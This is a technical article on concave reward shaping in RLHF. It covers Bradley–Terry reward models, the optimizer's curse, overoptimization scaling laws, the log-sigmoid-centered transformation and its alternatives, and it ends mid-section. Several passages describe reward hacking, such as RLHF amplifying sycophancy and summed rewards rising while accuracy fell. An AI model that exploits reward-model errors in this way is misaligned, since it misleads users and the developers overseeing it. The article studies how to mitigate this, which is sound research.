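# Concave reward shaping as a hedge against reward model error

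## Reward models, their errors, and what optimization does to them

Concave reward shaping modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training language models on human preferences. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Shaping transforms the scores before this last step, using an increasing function that flattens toward the top, so that a response that already scores well gains little from scoring higher. Interest in such functions comes largely from the fact that reward models contain errors, and a language model trained hard against one drifts toward responses that score highly because of those errors. Flattening the top of the scale seems an obvious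 precaution, though it might also help for other reasons, some unrelated to error.

### From comparisons to scores

Raters in this method do not grade responses; they say which of two they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that the probability of a rater preferring response y₁ to response y₂ on prompt x depends only on the difference between their scores r:

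P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The reward model that computes r is usually a language model with an output layer that produces a single number. Training adjusts its weights to maximize the probability of the choices in the data.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so only differences between responses to the same prompt have meaning. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the model fits the data equally well if every score is shifted by an arbitrary amount C(x) that depends only on the prompt. A response that scores 4 on a cooking question is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on a legal question, and a score of zero has no special meaning.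 This does no harm when ranking responses to the same prompt, but it matters once a curved function is applied to the scores. C(x) then affects whether a response lands on the steep or the flat part of the curve, and preference data can't determine C(x). Shaping methods therefore first subtract a reference score, which is the score of a response that counts as good enough for that prompt.

### Two ways of optimizing a score

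Call the language model before reward optimization the reference policy, π₀. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, here to responses.) The usual training objective is to find the policy π that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from π₀:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over responses sampled from π. The density ratio is how many times more likely a response is under π than under π₀. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and the coefficient β sets the penalty per nat.

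The best policy has a closed form. Let Z(x) be the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over the reference policy's responses, and define

π₁(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective leaves β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π₁). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π₁. The optimum is therefore π₁, the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(r/β), though actual training runs only approximate it. The unknown C(x) cancels because it contributes the same factor to the numerator and Z(x). The smaller β is, the more a difference in score changes the policy. At β = 1, a one-point lead multiplies a response's probability relative to its rival's by 2.7, and at β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000.

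Best-of-N doesn't train the policy. It draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this too is a reweighting of the reference policy. If a fraction U of the reference policy's responses score no higher than a given one, best-of-N multiplies that response's probability by N · U^(N−1). With N = 64, the best response becomes 64 times as likely, while the probability of a median response falls almost to zero. The divergence from the reference policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which grows slowly with N. Researchers like the method for experiments because they can adjust its strength by changing N alone.

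### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose that N responses all have a true value of zero, and that the reward model scores each one with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest score is too high on average, by an amount that grows with N. The table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives its expected value as 1.03 for N = 4 and 2.34 for N = 64. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) provides an approximation formula that gives 3.25 for N = 1,024. The top-scoring response's apparent advantage is entirely noise. Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse, and it is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions.

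Real responses differ in quality, so selecting those with high scores does improve quality. The size of the improvement depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from quality and how much from noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the formula for a normally distributed true value X and independent normal noise Z. When a score is above average, a fraction Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) of the excess comes, on average, from true value. That fraction is one half if quality and noise vary equally. The table compares the two cases, in units of the noise's standard deviation.

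| N | KL from the reference policy (nats) | Winner's score, all responses equally good | Winner's score, quality varies as much as noise | Winner's true value in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.25 | 4.60 | 2.30 |

The last column keeps rising. This kind of noise wastes half the effort and makes the score a poor predictor of true quality, but it never makes further selection harmful. Gao and colleagues inferred that when true quality falls under heavy optimization, either the noise has a less convenient distribution than this one or some other kind of error is involved.

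More data reduces random error. Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using accuracy on a small test set rather than a reward model's score. Small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions, four candidates at a time, and the best candidate replaced the current instruction whenever it scored higher on the test set. The final score overstated accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

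### Errors that more data leaves in place

Systematic error behaves differently, because the reward model learns it along with everything else. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) works through a small example in which a bias in some raters' judgments moves the probability of preferring one response over another from 0.50 to 0.53. A Bradley–Terry model that fits the data perfectly then scores the favored response 0.12 points higher. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same raters would only make the 0.12 estimate more precise. This difference is negligible at β = 1, but at β = 0.05 the optimal policy raises the odds of the favored response over its rival to 11 times their value under the reference policy.

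Researchers have traced sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, from the labels through to the model's behavior. Shapira and colleagues prove their results for unlimited preference data and exact optimization, so the problem they describe does not come from having too little data. They also took a set of prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses to each that agree and 64 that correct the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N amplified the existing differences in score, so as N grew, the model agreed more often on those prompts and less often on the rest.

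Newer and stronger reward models have this problem too. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, most of them near the top of the public rankings, and found errors connected with length, expressed confidence, sycophancy, the writing style of particular language models, and the order of answers. When a correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Correcting one bias can also leave another in its place. An older model overrated long answers, but several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, overrated short answers and could rank a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

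A model can also have errors that don't show up on the available data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme example outside language modeling. An analyst fits a straight line to the outcomes of treatments at levels spread evenly between 0 and 1. The line rises, so the model predicts the best outcome at level 1, where the real outcome is zero. The model's average error on the historical data can be arbitrarily small, yet none of the predicted benefit is real. Sampling more data in the same way would not help much, because the problem lies in one small region, which is where the optimizer picks its treatment. The same problem can occur with reward models whenever training pushes the language model toward responses unlike those that raters compared.

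### Measuring overoptimization

Checking whether optimization has gone too far requires a measure of quality that is not itself being optimized. Human judgments would work, but tracking quality throughout optimization requires a great many of them. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced a substitute that most later work has copied or adapted. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and tracked both scores, using the gold reward only as a check. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

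It occurred with both methods. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gold reward followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-N
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. The best-of-N curve is a parabola: it peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gold reward of a²/(4b), and then comes down. Gao and colleagues chose its form from runs with N up to 1,000, and it went on to predict runs with N up to 60,000, which is good evidence that it is more than a convenient fit. They read a as reflecting mainly the random noise discussed above, and b as reflecting mainly the failure of the reward model on responses far from its training data. Larger proxies had a smaller b. More comparisons helped too, once there were more than about 2,000; below that the proxies barely beat chance. Doubtless the averages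 conceal a good deal. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, at 0.90 and −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold reward of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's, which is a reminder that the gold reward is itself the output of a fallible model.

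The pattern does not require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the language model directly on preference pairs, when GPT-4's judgments serve as the gold reward.

What the 2022 experiments left open was the role of data. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model the true rewards of responses are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation s, the developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. No method can then gain more over the reference policy than

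s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second term in the minimum comes from the same arithmetic as the winner's curse. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest, and the best of 2M Gaussian draws is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. Aouad and colleagues construct a procedure that comes within a constant factor of the bound. In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, or by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data.

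Their experiments repeat the gold-reward design at a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached for any N up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57% for M. With noisy labels, log M fit marginally better than √(log M). The results strongly support steeply diminishing returns to data, but the exact shape of the curve is less certain. The experiments are also limited because the labels came from a model and the optimization only selected or reweighted sampled responses, without training the language model. The theory bounds how much optimization can raise the true reward but does not explain why the true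 reward later falls. In the proof of the lower bound, the proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, and optimizing such a proxy yields, on average, exactly the reward it predicts. The proof therefore excludes the systematic errors that Shapira and Fein and their colleagues measured.

### Concavity, pessimism and the rival explanations

A function is concave if its slope never increases, so each unit of input adds no more than the one before. Concave shaping applies an increasing function to the reward model's score, with a slope that falls as the score rises. Raising one response's score from 1 to 2 therefore adds more to the shaped reward than raising another's from 5 to 6.

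Pessimism means valuing an option less the more uncertain its estimated reward is. If two responses have the same score, the one with the less certain score is valued less.

Concave shaping uses only the score, whereas pessimism needs an estimate of uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model does not provide one. Yet the two might have much the same effect if high scores are also the uncertain ones, and the arithmetic of selection gives some reason to think they often are. This raises the question of whether concave shaping, where it works, is a hidden form of pessimism. There are five possible explanations for why it works, and more than one may be true.

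Shaping may be a hedge against reward model error. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably distinguish a very good response from a marginally better one, and flattening the score means that training rewards the difference very little. If this is the main explanation, shaping should help most where the reward model is least reliable at the top of its range, and it would be unnecessary with a perfect reward model. But Fein and colleagues observe that bounded transformations restrain the reward as a whole and cannot target one spurious feature, so a bias that affects middling scores would remain.

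Quality may also really have diminishing returns. Bradley–Terry scores measure how reliably people prefer one response to another, not how much they gain from it. A reader may nearly always prefer a polished answer to a plain correct one but benefit very little from the polish. Wang and colleagues also make this argument. If it is right, shaping would be justified even with a flawless reward model. Shaping would also direct training toward prompts on which the language model still does badly.

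Concave shaping can also help when developers score several qualities of a response separately and add the scores, but need the response to be acceptable on every quality. With plain addition, a very helpful response can score well despite being harmful. Applying a concave function to each score before adding limits how much a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another, even if none of the scores contains an error.

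Concave shaping may help partly because it weakens optimization. The optimal policy depends on scores only through r/β, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. A function that compresses high scores also shrinks many of the score differences that move the policy away from its reference, so some of its benefit may come from an effect similar to stopping training earlier. If so, a larger KL penalty or a shorter training run should work about as well.

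Finally, shaping may make training steadier. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends a sigmoid of the score relative to a reference, which is concave only above the reference, partly because a bounded reward stabilizes reinforcement learning. Without a bound, an occasional extreme score can dominate an update. Bounding the reward would therefore help the training algorithm even if every extreme score were accurate.

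## How concave shaping changes what is rewarded

Wang and colleagues derived the log-sigmoid-centered (LSC) transformation, a standard concave shaping function, from a definition of a good response, not from a decision to flatten the scores. They asked what a language model trained to give good responses should produce, then worked backward to the reward that would train a model to produce it.

### Deriving the LSC transformation

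For each prompt x, choose one response to serve as the standard, and call any other response good if a rater would prefer it to that one. Raters vary, so a response is good only with some probability. The goal is a model that samples the way the reference policy would if only its good responses counted. In principle one could build such a model with no training at all, by drawing responses from the reference policy, asking a rater to compare each with the standard, and discarding the losers. Write G = 1 when a response is good. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of the survivors:

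p(y | x, G = 1) ∝ π₀(y | x) · p(G = 1 | x, y)

Wang and colleagues raise the last factor to the power 1/β to make the selection adjustable. When 1/β is a whole number, this is the same as keeping a response only if it wins that many independent comparisons in a row.

KL-penalized training on any reward u has its optimum at π₀ · exp(u/β), apart from a normalizing constant. The two distributions match if exp(u) equals p(G = 1 | x, y), so the reward has to be the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. The Bradley–Terry model supplies that probability. If r_ref(x) is the score of the standard response, the reference score, then

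u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

The arbitrary shift C(x) raises both scores equally and cancels.

Let z be a response's score minus the reference score. When z is well below zero, log σ(z) is nearly equal to z, so shaping barely changes it. When z is well above zero, log σ(z) is about −e^(−z), which approaches zero as z grows. Raising z from −4 to 0 adds 3.3 to the shaped reward, but raising it from 0 to 4 adds less than 0.7.

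Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses that beat the standard with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. Their raw scores differ by log 999 − log 99, or about 2.3 points. At β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the better response's probability relative to the other's by about 10, while training on shaped scores multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. A smaller β widens the gap, and at β = 0.1 the factors are about 11 billion and 1.09. For responses that rarely beat the standard, raw and shaped scores have nearly the same effect. At β = 1, going from a 1% to a 10% chance of beating the standard multiplies relative probability by 11 with raw scores and by 10 with shaped ones.

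### Adding dimensions as a logical AND

Suppose now that separate reward models score helpfulness and harmlessness, and that a response should be good on both. By the same argument, the right reward is the logarithm of the probability that it is good on both. Wang and colleagues point out that the individual scores cannot determine this probability, because each describes only its own dimension. They therefore assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgment on one dimension is independent of the judgment on the other. The joint probability is then a product, its logarithm is a sum, and the reward for n dimensions becomes

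u(x, y) = Σ log σ(rᵢ(x, y) − r_ref,i(x))

The assumption allows helpful responses to be harmful more often than unhelpful ones. It rules out only a link between helpfulness and harmfulness that remains once the prompt and response are fixed, such as when a strict rater marks the same text down for both.

The paper's second example shows how summing shaped scores limits the extent to which a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. One response has a 0.9 chance of beating the standard on each of two dimensions, while another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Converted to raw scores, both pairs add up to log 81, or 4.39, so training on the raw sum does not favor either response. The shaped sums are log 0.81 and log 0.4455, so at β = 1 training multiplies the first response's probability relative to the second's by about 1.8.

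Independence hardly matters in this example. Two events with probability 0.9 each must occur together between 80% and 90% of the time, while for probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99 the range is 44% to 45%. Whatever the dependence, the joint probability for the balanced response is between 1.8 and 2.05 times as high. Independence matters much more when there are many criteria. With ten dimensions at 0.9 each, it implies a joint probability of 35%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. Long lists of criteria are now common in rubric-based training, where a language model judges each response against a set of written criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects that the usual weighted sum treats a rubric as an unordered checklist and ignores how its criteria depend on one another. Its method builds a graph of those dependencies for each query and adjusts the criterion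 scores before adding them.

### The slope as a weight

Let F(r₁, …, rₙ) be any smooth reward built from n scores, and let r̄ᵢ be the average score on dimension i among the responses that the model currently produces. For a response close to that average,

F(r) ≈ F(r̄) + Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄ᵢ), where wᵢ = ∂F/∂rᵢ at r̄

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses whose reward is above average, so the constant F(r̄) doesn't affect the direction of training, and only the weighted sum does. If gᵢ is the gradient that dimension i would produce alone, the gradient of the whole objective is approximately Σ wᵢgᵢ. In the short run, training on a curved reward is therefore like training on a weighted sum whose weights are the slopes of the curve, except that these weights change as the scores change.

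The slope of log σ(z), which sets the weight on each dimension, is 1 − σ(z), the probability of losing to the standard. For the response with chances of 0.45 and 0.99, the weak dimension has a weight of 0.55 and the strong one 0.01, a ratio of 55 to 1. For the balanced response, both weights are 0.1, so the total weight falls from 0.56 to 0.2. Relative to a fixed KL penalty, LSC therefore optimizes the reward less strongly as responses improve, which might explain part of its benefit.

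How much of this effect remains depends on the training algorithm. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many developers now use, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* includes a proof that any linear rescaling of the reward then cancels out. For example, *GDPO* (2026) shows that two responses with rewards of 0 and 2 get the same normalized values as two with rewards of 0 and 1. Every smooth curve is nearly straight over a narrow range, so if all the responses to a prompt score about equally well, GRPO will undo most of what LSC does to a single score, including the shift of effort from prompts that the model handles well to those it handles badly. GRPO keeps the relative weights of the dimensions because it divides their sum as a whole. Those weights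 would be lost if a developer applied the method proposed in *GDPO* after shaping, because it normalizes each dimension separately before adding them.

### Choosing the reference score

The reference score sets where the curve bends. Wang and colleagues recommend using the score of a response that is good, that the model can realistically achieve, and that lies where the reward model still makes meaningful predictions. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that", since a refusal is harmless enough. Refusals don't work as a standard for helpfulness, so for that they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the reference policy and trained two small predictors, one for the mean score and one for the standard deviation. Assuming the scores were normally distributed, they set the reference at the 85th percentile, about one standard deviation above the mean.

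Using the same reference value for every prompt fails because it leaves the shift C(x) in place. Suppose this shift alone makes responses to one prompt score between 4 and 6 and responses to another score between −6 and −4. With a reference of zero, the log-sigmoid has a slope of 0.007 at a typical response to the first prompt and 0.993 at a typical response to the second. Training therefore largely ignores the first prompt and treats the second as though there were no shaping. Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid without centering did worse than the raw score. Centering without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the closed-form optimum predicts.

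Even a prompt-specific reference can be set badly. If it is too high, every response falls on the straight part of the curve, where shaping has no effect. If it is too low, the reward flattens while the responses are still poor. With several dimensions, the reference scores also serve in place of explicit weights. For a response that had just matched the helpfulness reference, lowering that reference by two points cuts the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.12, which shifts training toward harmlessness. When Wang and colleagues combined the two dimensions, they set both references at the median for best-of-N, but used the 75th percentile for helpfulness in reinforcement learning.

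### Other curves for a single score

Several other functions flatten high scores. Some are not concave throughout, and a concave function need not have an upper bound. For example, log(1 + z) is concave for positive z but grows without limit. It rises by 0.69 between z = 0 and z = 1, by another 0.69 between 1 and 3, and by another 0.69 between 3 and 7. LSC can rise by no more than 0.69 in total above the reference score, however high the score goes.

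Much of this variety comes from economics and from work on agents with several goals. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, started from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe a consumer who gains a lot from the first loaf of bread and less from each one after it. Their transformation is a straight line below a threshold and a curve above it. The curve has slope (1 + z)^(−γ), where z is now the reward minus the threshold and γ sets how quickly returns diminish. With γ = 1 the curve is log(1 + z), and with γ above 1 it has a ceiling at 1/(γ − 1). The line must have a slope of at least 1 for the whole function to be concave. After searching over a few settings, they chose γ = 1, a slope of 2 for the line and a threshold of 0 for every prompt. The fixed threshold is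 open to the objection about constant references.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, designed functions to make agents in small grid worlds avoid losses on any objective without ignoring gains. Their exponential loss aversion function (ELA) has a ceiling. They left the linear-exponential version (LELA) and the split version (SFELLA) without one because they wanted the agent to keep responding to positive rewards.

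| Function of the lead z | Slope | Concave throughout? | Bounded above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSC: log σ(z) | 1 − σ(z) | Yes | Yes, at 0 |
| Centered sigmoid: σ(z) | σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) | No, convex below z = 0 | Yes, at 1 |
| Ceiling: the smaller of z and c | 1 below c, 0 above | Yes | Yes, at c |
| Two-sided clipping to the range a to b | 1 inside the range, 0 outside | No | Yes, at b |
| ELA: 1 − e^(−z) | e^(−z) | Yes | Yes, at 1 |
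| LELA: z + 1 − e^(−z) | 1 + e^(−z) | Yes | No |
| SFELLA: log(1 + z) above 0, 1 − e^(−z) below | 1/(1 + z) above 0, e^(−z) below | Yes | No |
| Inada, chosen settings: log(1 + z) above 0, 2z below | 1/(1 + z) above 0, 2 below | Yes | No |

The functions also differ greatly at low scores. At z = −5, the slope is 148 for ELA, 0.99 for LSC and 0.007 for the centered sigmoid. One very low score could therefore dominate training under ELA but would have almost no effect under the sigmoid.

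*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* still recommends the centered sigmoid, averaged over one or more responses sampled from the reference policy. Training starts from that policy, so the new responses' reward leads over the reference responses begin near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest, and few responses should lie far down the convex part. One reference response per prompt was enough, while using none worked much worse.

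If p is the probability of beating the standard, the raw score is log(p/(1 − p)), the LSC reward is log p, and the sigmoid is p. Training on the sigmoid thus maximizes the average win rate, with no preference for consistency. A model that wins half its comparisons on each of two prompts gets the same average sigmoid reward as one that wins 99% on the first and 1% on the second. LSC gives the first model an average of −0.69 and the second −2.31. Adding sigmoids across dimensions does not produce a logical AND either. A response with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98 gets a total of 1.00, while one with 0.49 on both gets 0.98.

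The same paper proves that the sigmoid gives the lowest-variance gradient "among unbiased shaping functions". "Unbiased" means that the average reward equals σ(z), so the theorem only compares the sigmoid with noisier versions of itself, such as a reward that is 1 with probability σ(z) and 0 otherwise. It does not show that the sigmoid has any advantage over LSC, because LSC has a different average reward.

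Two-sided clipping isn't concave, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the lower limit. Responses that score below that limit all get the same reward, even if some are worse than others. The usual version sets the limits one standard deviation either side of the running average score. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, make a case for clipping when the scores come from a rubric and a judge. Each score is the log-probability that the judge answers "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". With the language model Mistral-7B as judge, responses that met a criterion scored about 22 points higher on average than those that didn't, but the gap varied widely between criteria. Criteria with equal nominal weights therefore had unequal influence. A standard sigmoid is too narrow for scores like these and turns nearly all of them into 0 or 1.

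When Fan and colleagues rescaled every criterion to the same gap, using the true labels, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise. They instead clip each criterion at limits estimated from the current group's typical low and high scores. Differences in scale can also cause problems for concave shaping. A one-point difference in Bradley–Terry scores always means the same odds of being preferred, but this may not be true of scores from a judge, so a curve that bends in the right place for one criterion can be flat or straight for another.

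### Functions that combine several scores

Other methods combine the dimensions in a single step. Taking the minimum allows no compensation between them. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), a study of functions that stand in for AND when neural networks learn from logical rules, points out that only the lowest input then has a nonzero slope, so the others provide no learning signal. Multiplying the inputs gives each one a slope equal to the product of the others, so two zeros remove the signal entirely. Taking the logarithm of the product, as LSC does with probabilities, gives each input x a slope of 1/x, regardless of the others.

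A soft minimum spreads the weight more evenly. In the table below, the temperature T sets how soft the minimum is, and wᵢ is the share of the weight on score i, e^(−rᵢ/T)/Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T). "Bounded above" refers to the case where all the scores rise together.

| Function of n scores | Slope for score i | Concave throughout? | Bounded above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 for the lowest score, 0 for the rest | Yes | No |
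| Soft minimum: −T log((1/n) Σ e^(−rᵢ/T)) | wᵢ | Yes | No |
| Softmin-weighted average: A = Σ wᵢrᵢ | wᵢ(1 − (rᵢ − A)/T) | No | No |
| Geometric mean of positive scores: M = (r₁ · … · rₙ)^(1/n) | M/(n·rᵢ) | Yes | No |

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) uses the softmin-weighted average under the name soft max-min. It looks much like the soft minimum but violates Williams's requirement that raising one score should never lower the total, which applies to every combining function. The slope turns negative for any score more than T above the average A, so training would reward a language model for lowering that score. With T = 1 and one score fixed at 0, raising the other from 1 to 3 cuts the combined reward from 0.27 to 0.14.

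The geometric mean lets a high score make up for a low one, but the lower a score falls, the more the other must rise to offset each further drop. Scores of 1 and 100 combine to 10, the same as two scores of 10. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules, prefers the geometric mean or a smooth minimum to the ordinary average, because when improving one property greatly worsens another, the highest average may come from sacrificing one completely. The geometric mean needs positive scores, so *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking lists of recommendations, rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1 within a group of candidates and raises anything below a small floor to that floor. The choice of floor can change which candidate ranks higher. Candidates with scores of (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3) combine to 0.1 and 0.3 when the floor is 0.01, but to 0.32 and 0.3 when it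 is 0.1.

LSC resembles a minimum only when some dimensions are above their references. Below the reference, its slope never exceeds 1, so two bad dimensions get nearly equal weight even if one is far worse. For example, leads of −2 and −8 give a shaped total of −10.1, almost the same as the −10.0 from two leads of −5, although the minimums are −8 and −5. When every dimension is well below its reference, LSC is close to plain addition, and a gain in one dimension can again offset a loss in another.

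Applying a curve to each score before adding has no effect on yes-or-no criteria, because the scores can only be 0 or 1 and a straight line can pass through the curve's values at both points. Yet adding such scores can reward the wrong behavior. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a sum of rewards for correctness, format and length in which a correct but badly formatted answer earns as much as a well-formatted wrong one. In the paper's mathematics runs, the total reward rose while accuracy fell, although no single reward was faulty. Its method changes the weights during training, giving more weight to dimensions whose average lags behind. These weights depend on the whole batch, whereas a curve sets the weight separately for each response.

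Another solution is to require several criteria at once. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) takes the minimum of three binary rewards, for format, length and diversity, so a response that fails any of them earns nothing. The drawback is that meeting two requirements earns no more than meeting none. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps the weighted average but groups some criteria into items that count only if every criterion in the group is met.

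### Which probability the derivation uses

The probability in the LSC derivation describes raters, whose choices vary even when the difference in quality is fixed. The derivation treats the score r as known. Two responses with a lead of 3 both get a shaped reward of −0.05, even if one is much like the responses that raters compared and the other is unlike anything in the data, because the formula has no term for uncertainty in the score. Wang and colleagues mention the unreliability of learned scores when discussing the practical advantages of their result, but neither of their theorems assumes it.

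Hahami and colleagues arrive at a formula that looks much like the soft minimum:

r̃(x, y) = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

The average in r̃ is over the possible values of one response's uncertain reward, whereas the soft minimum averages over several dimensions with known scores. If the reward is certain, r̃ equals r, so even a high score is not flattened, while LSC would still flatten it.

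## When concavity amounts to pessimism and when it does not

Suppose one response has an estimated reward of 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and another has an estimated reward of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A lower confidence bound subtracts k standard deviations from each estimate, so the second response ranks higher whenever k is above one third. With k = 1, the bounds are 1 and 2. Concave shaping cannot reverse the order of the estimates, because any increasing function gives 3 a higher value than 2.5. With a reference score of zero, for example, LSC turns the two estimates into −0.05 and −0.08, and the first response still ranks higher.

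### Shaping a single score

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the responses, so shaping a single score has no effect on it. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this as a formula. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at quantile u of the scores for a prompt, so that u = 0.99 is the boundary of the top 1%. The response that best-of-N selects then has an expected true reward of

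∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

A strictly increasing function keeps every response at the same quantile, so the integral stays the same. This doesn't hold for a hard ceiling, which gives all responses with rewards above it the same reward.

Shaping changes the result of KL-penalized training. If f is the shaping function, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(f(r)/β), and a flatter f brings these factors closer together. But the factor still rises with the score, so a response that scores highest because of an error gets the largest boost, though a smaller one than it would get from raw scores.

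Gui and colleagues describe a case in which the problem is the ranking of responses by score. The scores have Gaussian noise that is larger for responses of low true quality, so extreme scores come mostly from bad responses. As N grows, the selected response's quality approaches the level at which the noise is largest, and this can be worse than choosing at random. In four of the six simulations with this pattern, heavy selection lowered the true reward, even though rank accuracy was as high as 0.83 in one of them. No increasing function of the score would have helped, because it would have left the ranking unchanged. A lower confidence bound might have helped if it used a good estimate of each response's noise.

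Reward model error can also justify a flattened score without any pessimism. Suppose every response is either good, with a true reward of 1, or bad, with a true reward of 0, and the score adds independent Gaussian noise. By Bayes' rule, the expected true reward is then a sigmoid of the score, which flattens at the top because the true reward cannot exceed 1. A developer who was indifferent to uncertainty would still want to train on this expectation instead of the raw score. Gui and colleagues prove that with independent Gaussian or Laplace noise, the expected true reward never falls as the score rises. With heavy-tailed noise and bounded true rewards, it eventually falls back to the average over all responses, and no increasing function of the score can reproduce that. Such a fall may be uncommon in practice. Across five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt and many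 public reward models, Gui and colleagues found few cases in which more selection hurt, all of them in code generation.

For a single score, concave shaping and a lower confidence bound can coincide only if the uncertainty depends on nothing but the score. LSC can be written as

log σ(z) = z − log(1 + e^z)

where z is again the score minus the reference score. It is therefore a lower confidence bound for a reward model whose uncertainty, multiplied by k, happens to equal log(1 + e^z). That quantity is close to zero for poor responses and grows by almost a point for each point of z among very good ones. If uncertainty grew faster than that, the lower confidence bound would start to fall as the score rose, and no shaping function could match it.

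Applying an increasing function to a model's success rate, instead of its individual scores, has a similar limitation. *DecompRL* (2026) considers training objectives such as 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each succeeds with probability p. On a single problem, the same policies maximize this objective and p. With several problems, the choice of function can affect how much training focuses on each one. *CurveRL* (2026) argues that no such function is best in general, because the choice reflects the designer's attitude to risk.

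### Shaping before and after averaging

Concavity does penalize uncertainty if the developer has several possible values for a response's reward, shapes each one, and then averages. Let R be the uncertain reward, with mean μ and variance s². For a smooth function f and a small spread,

E[f(R)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ f″(μ) s²

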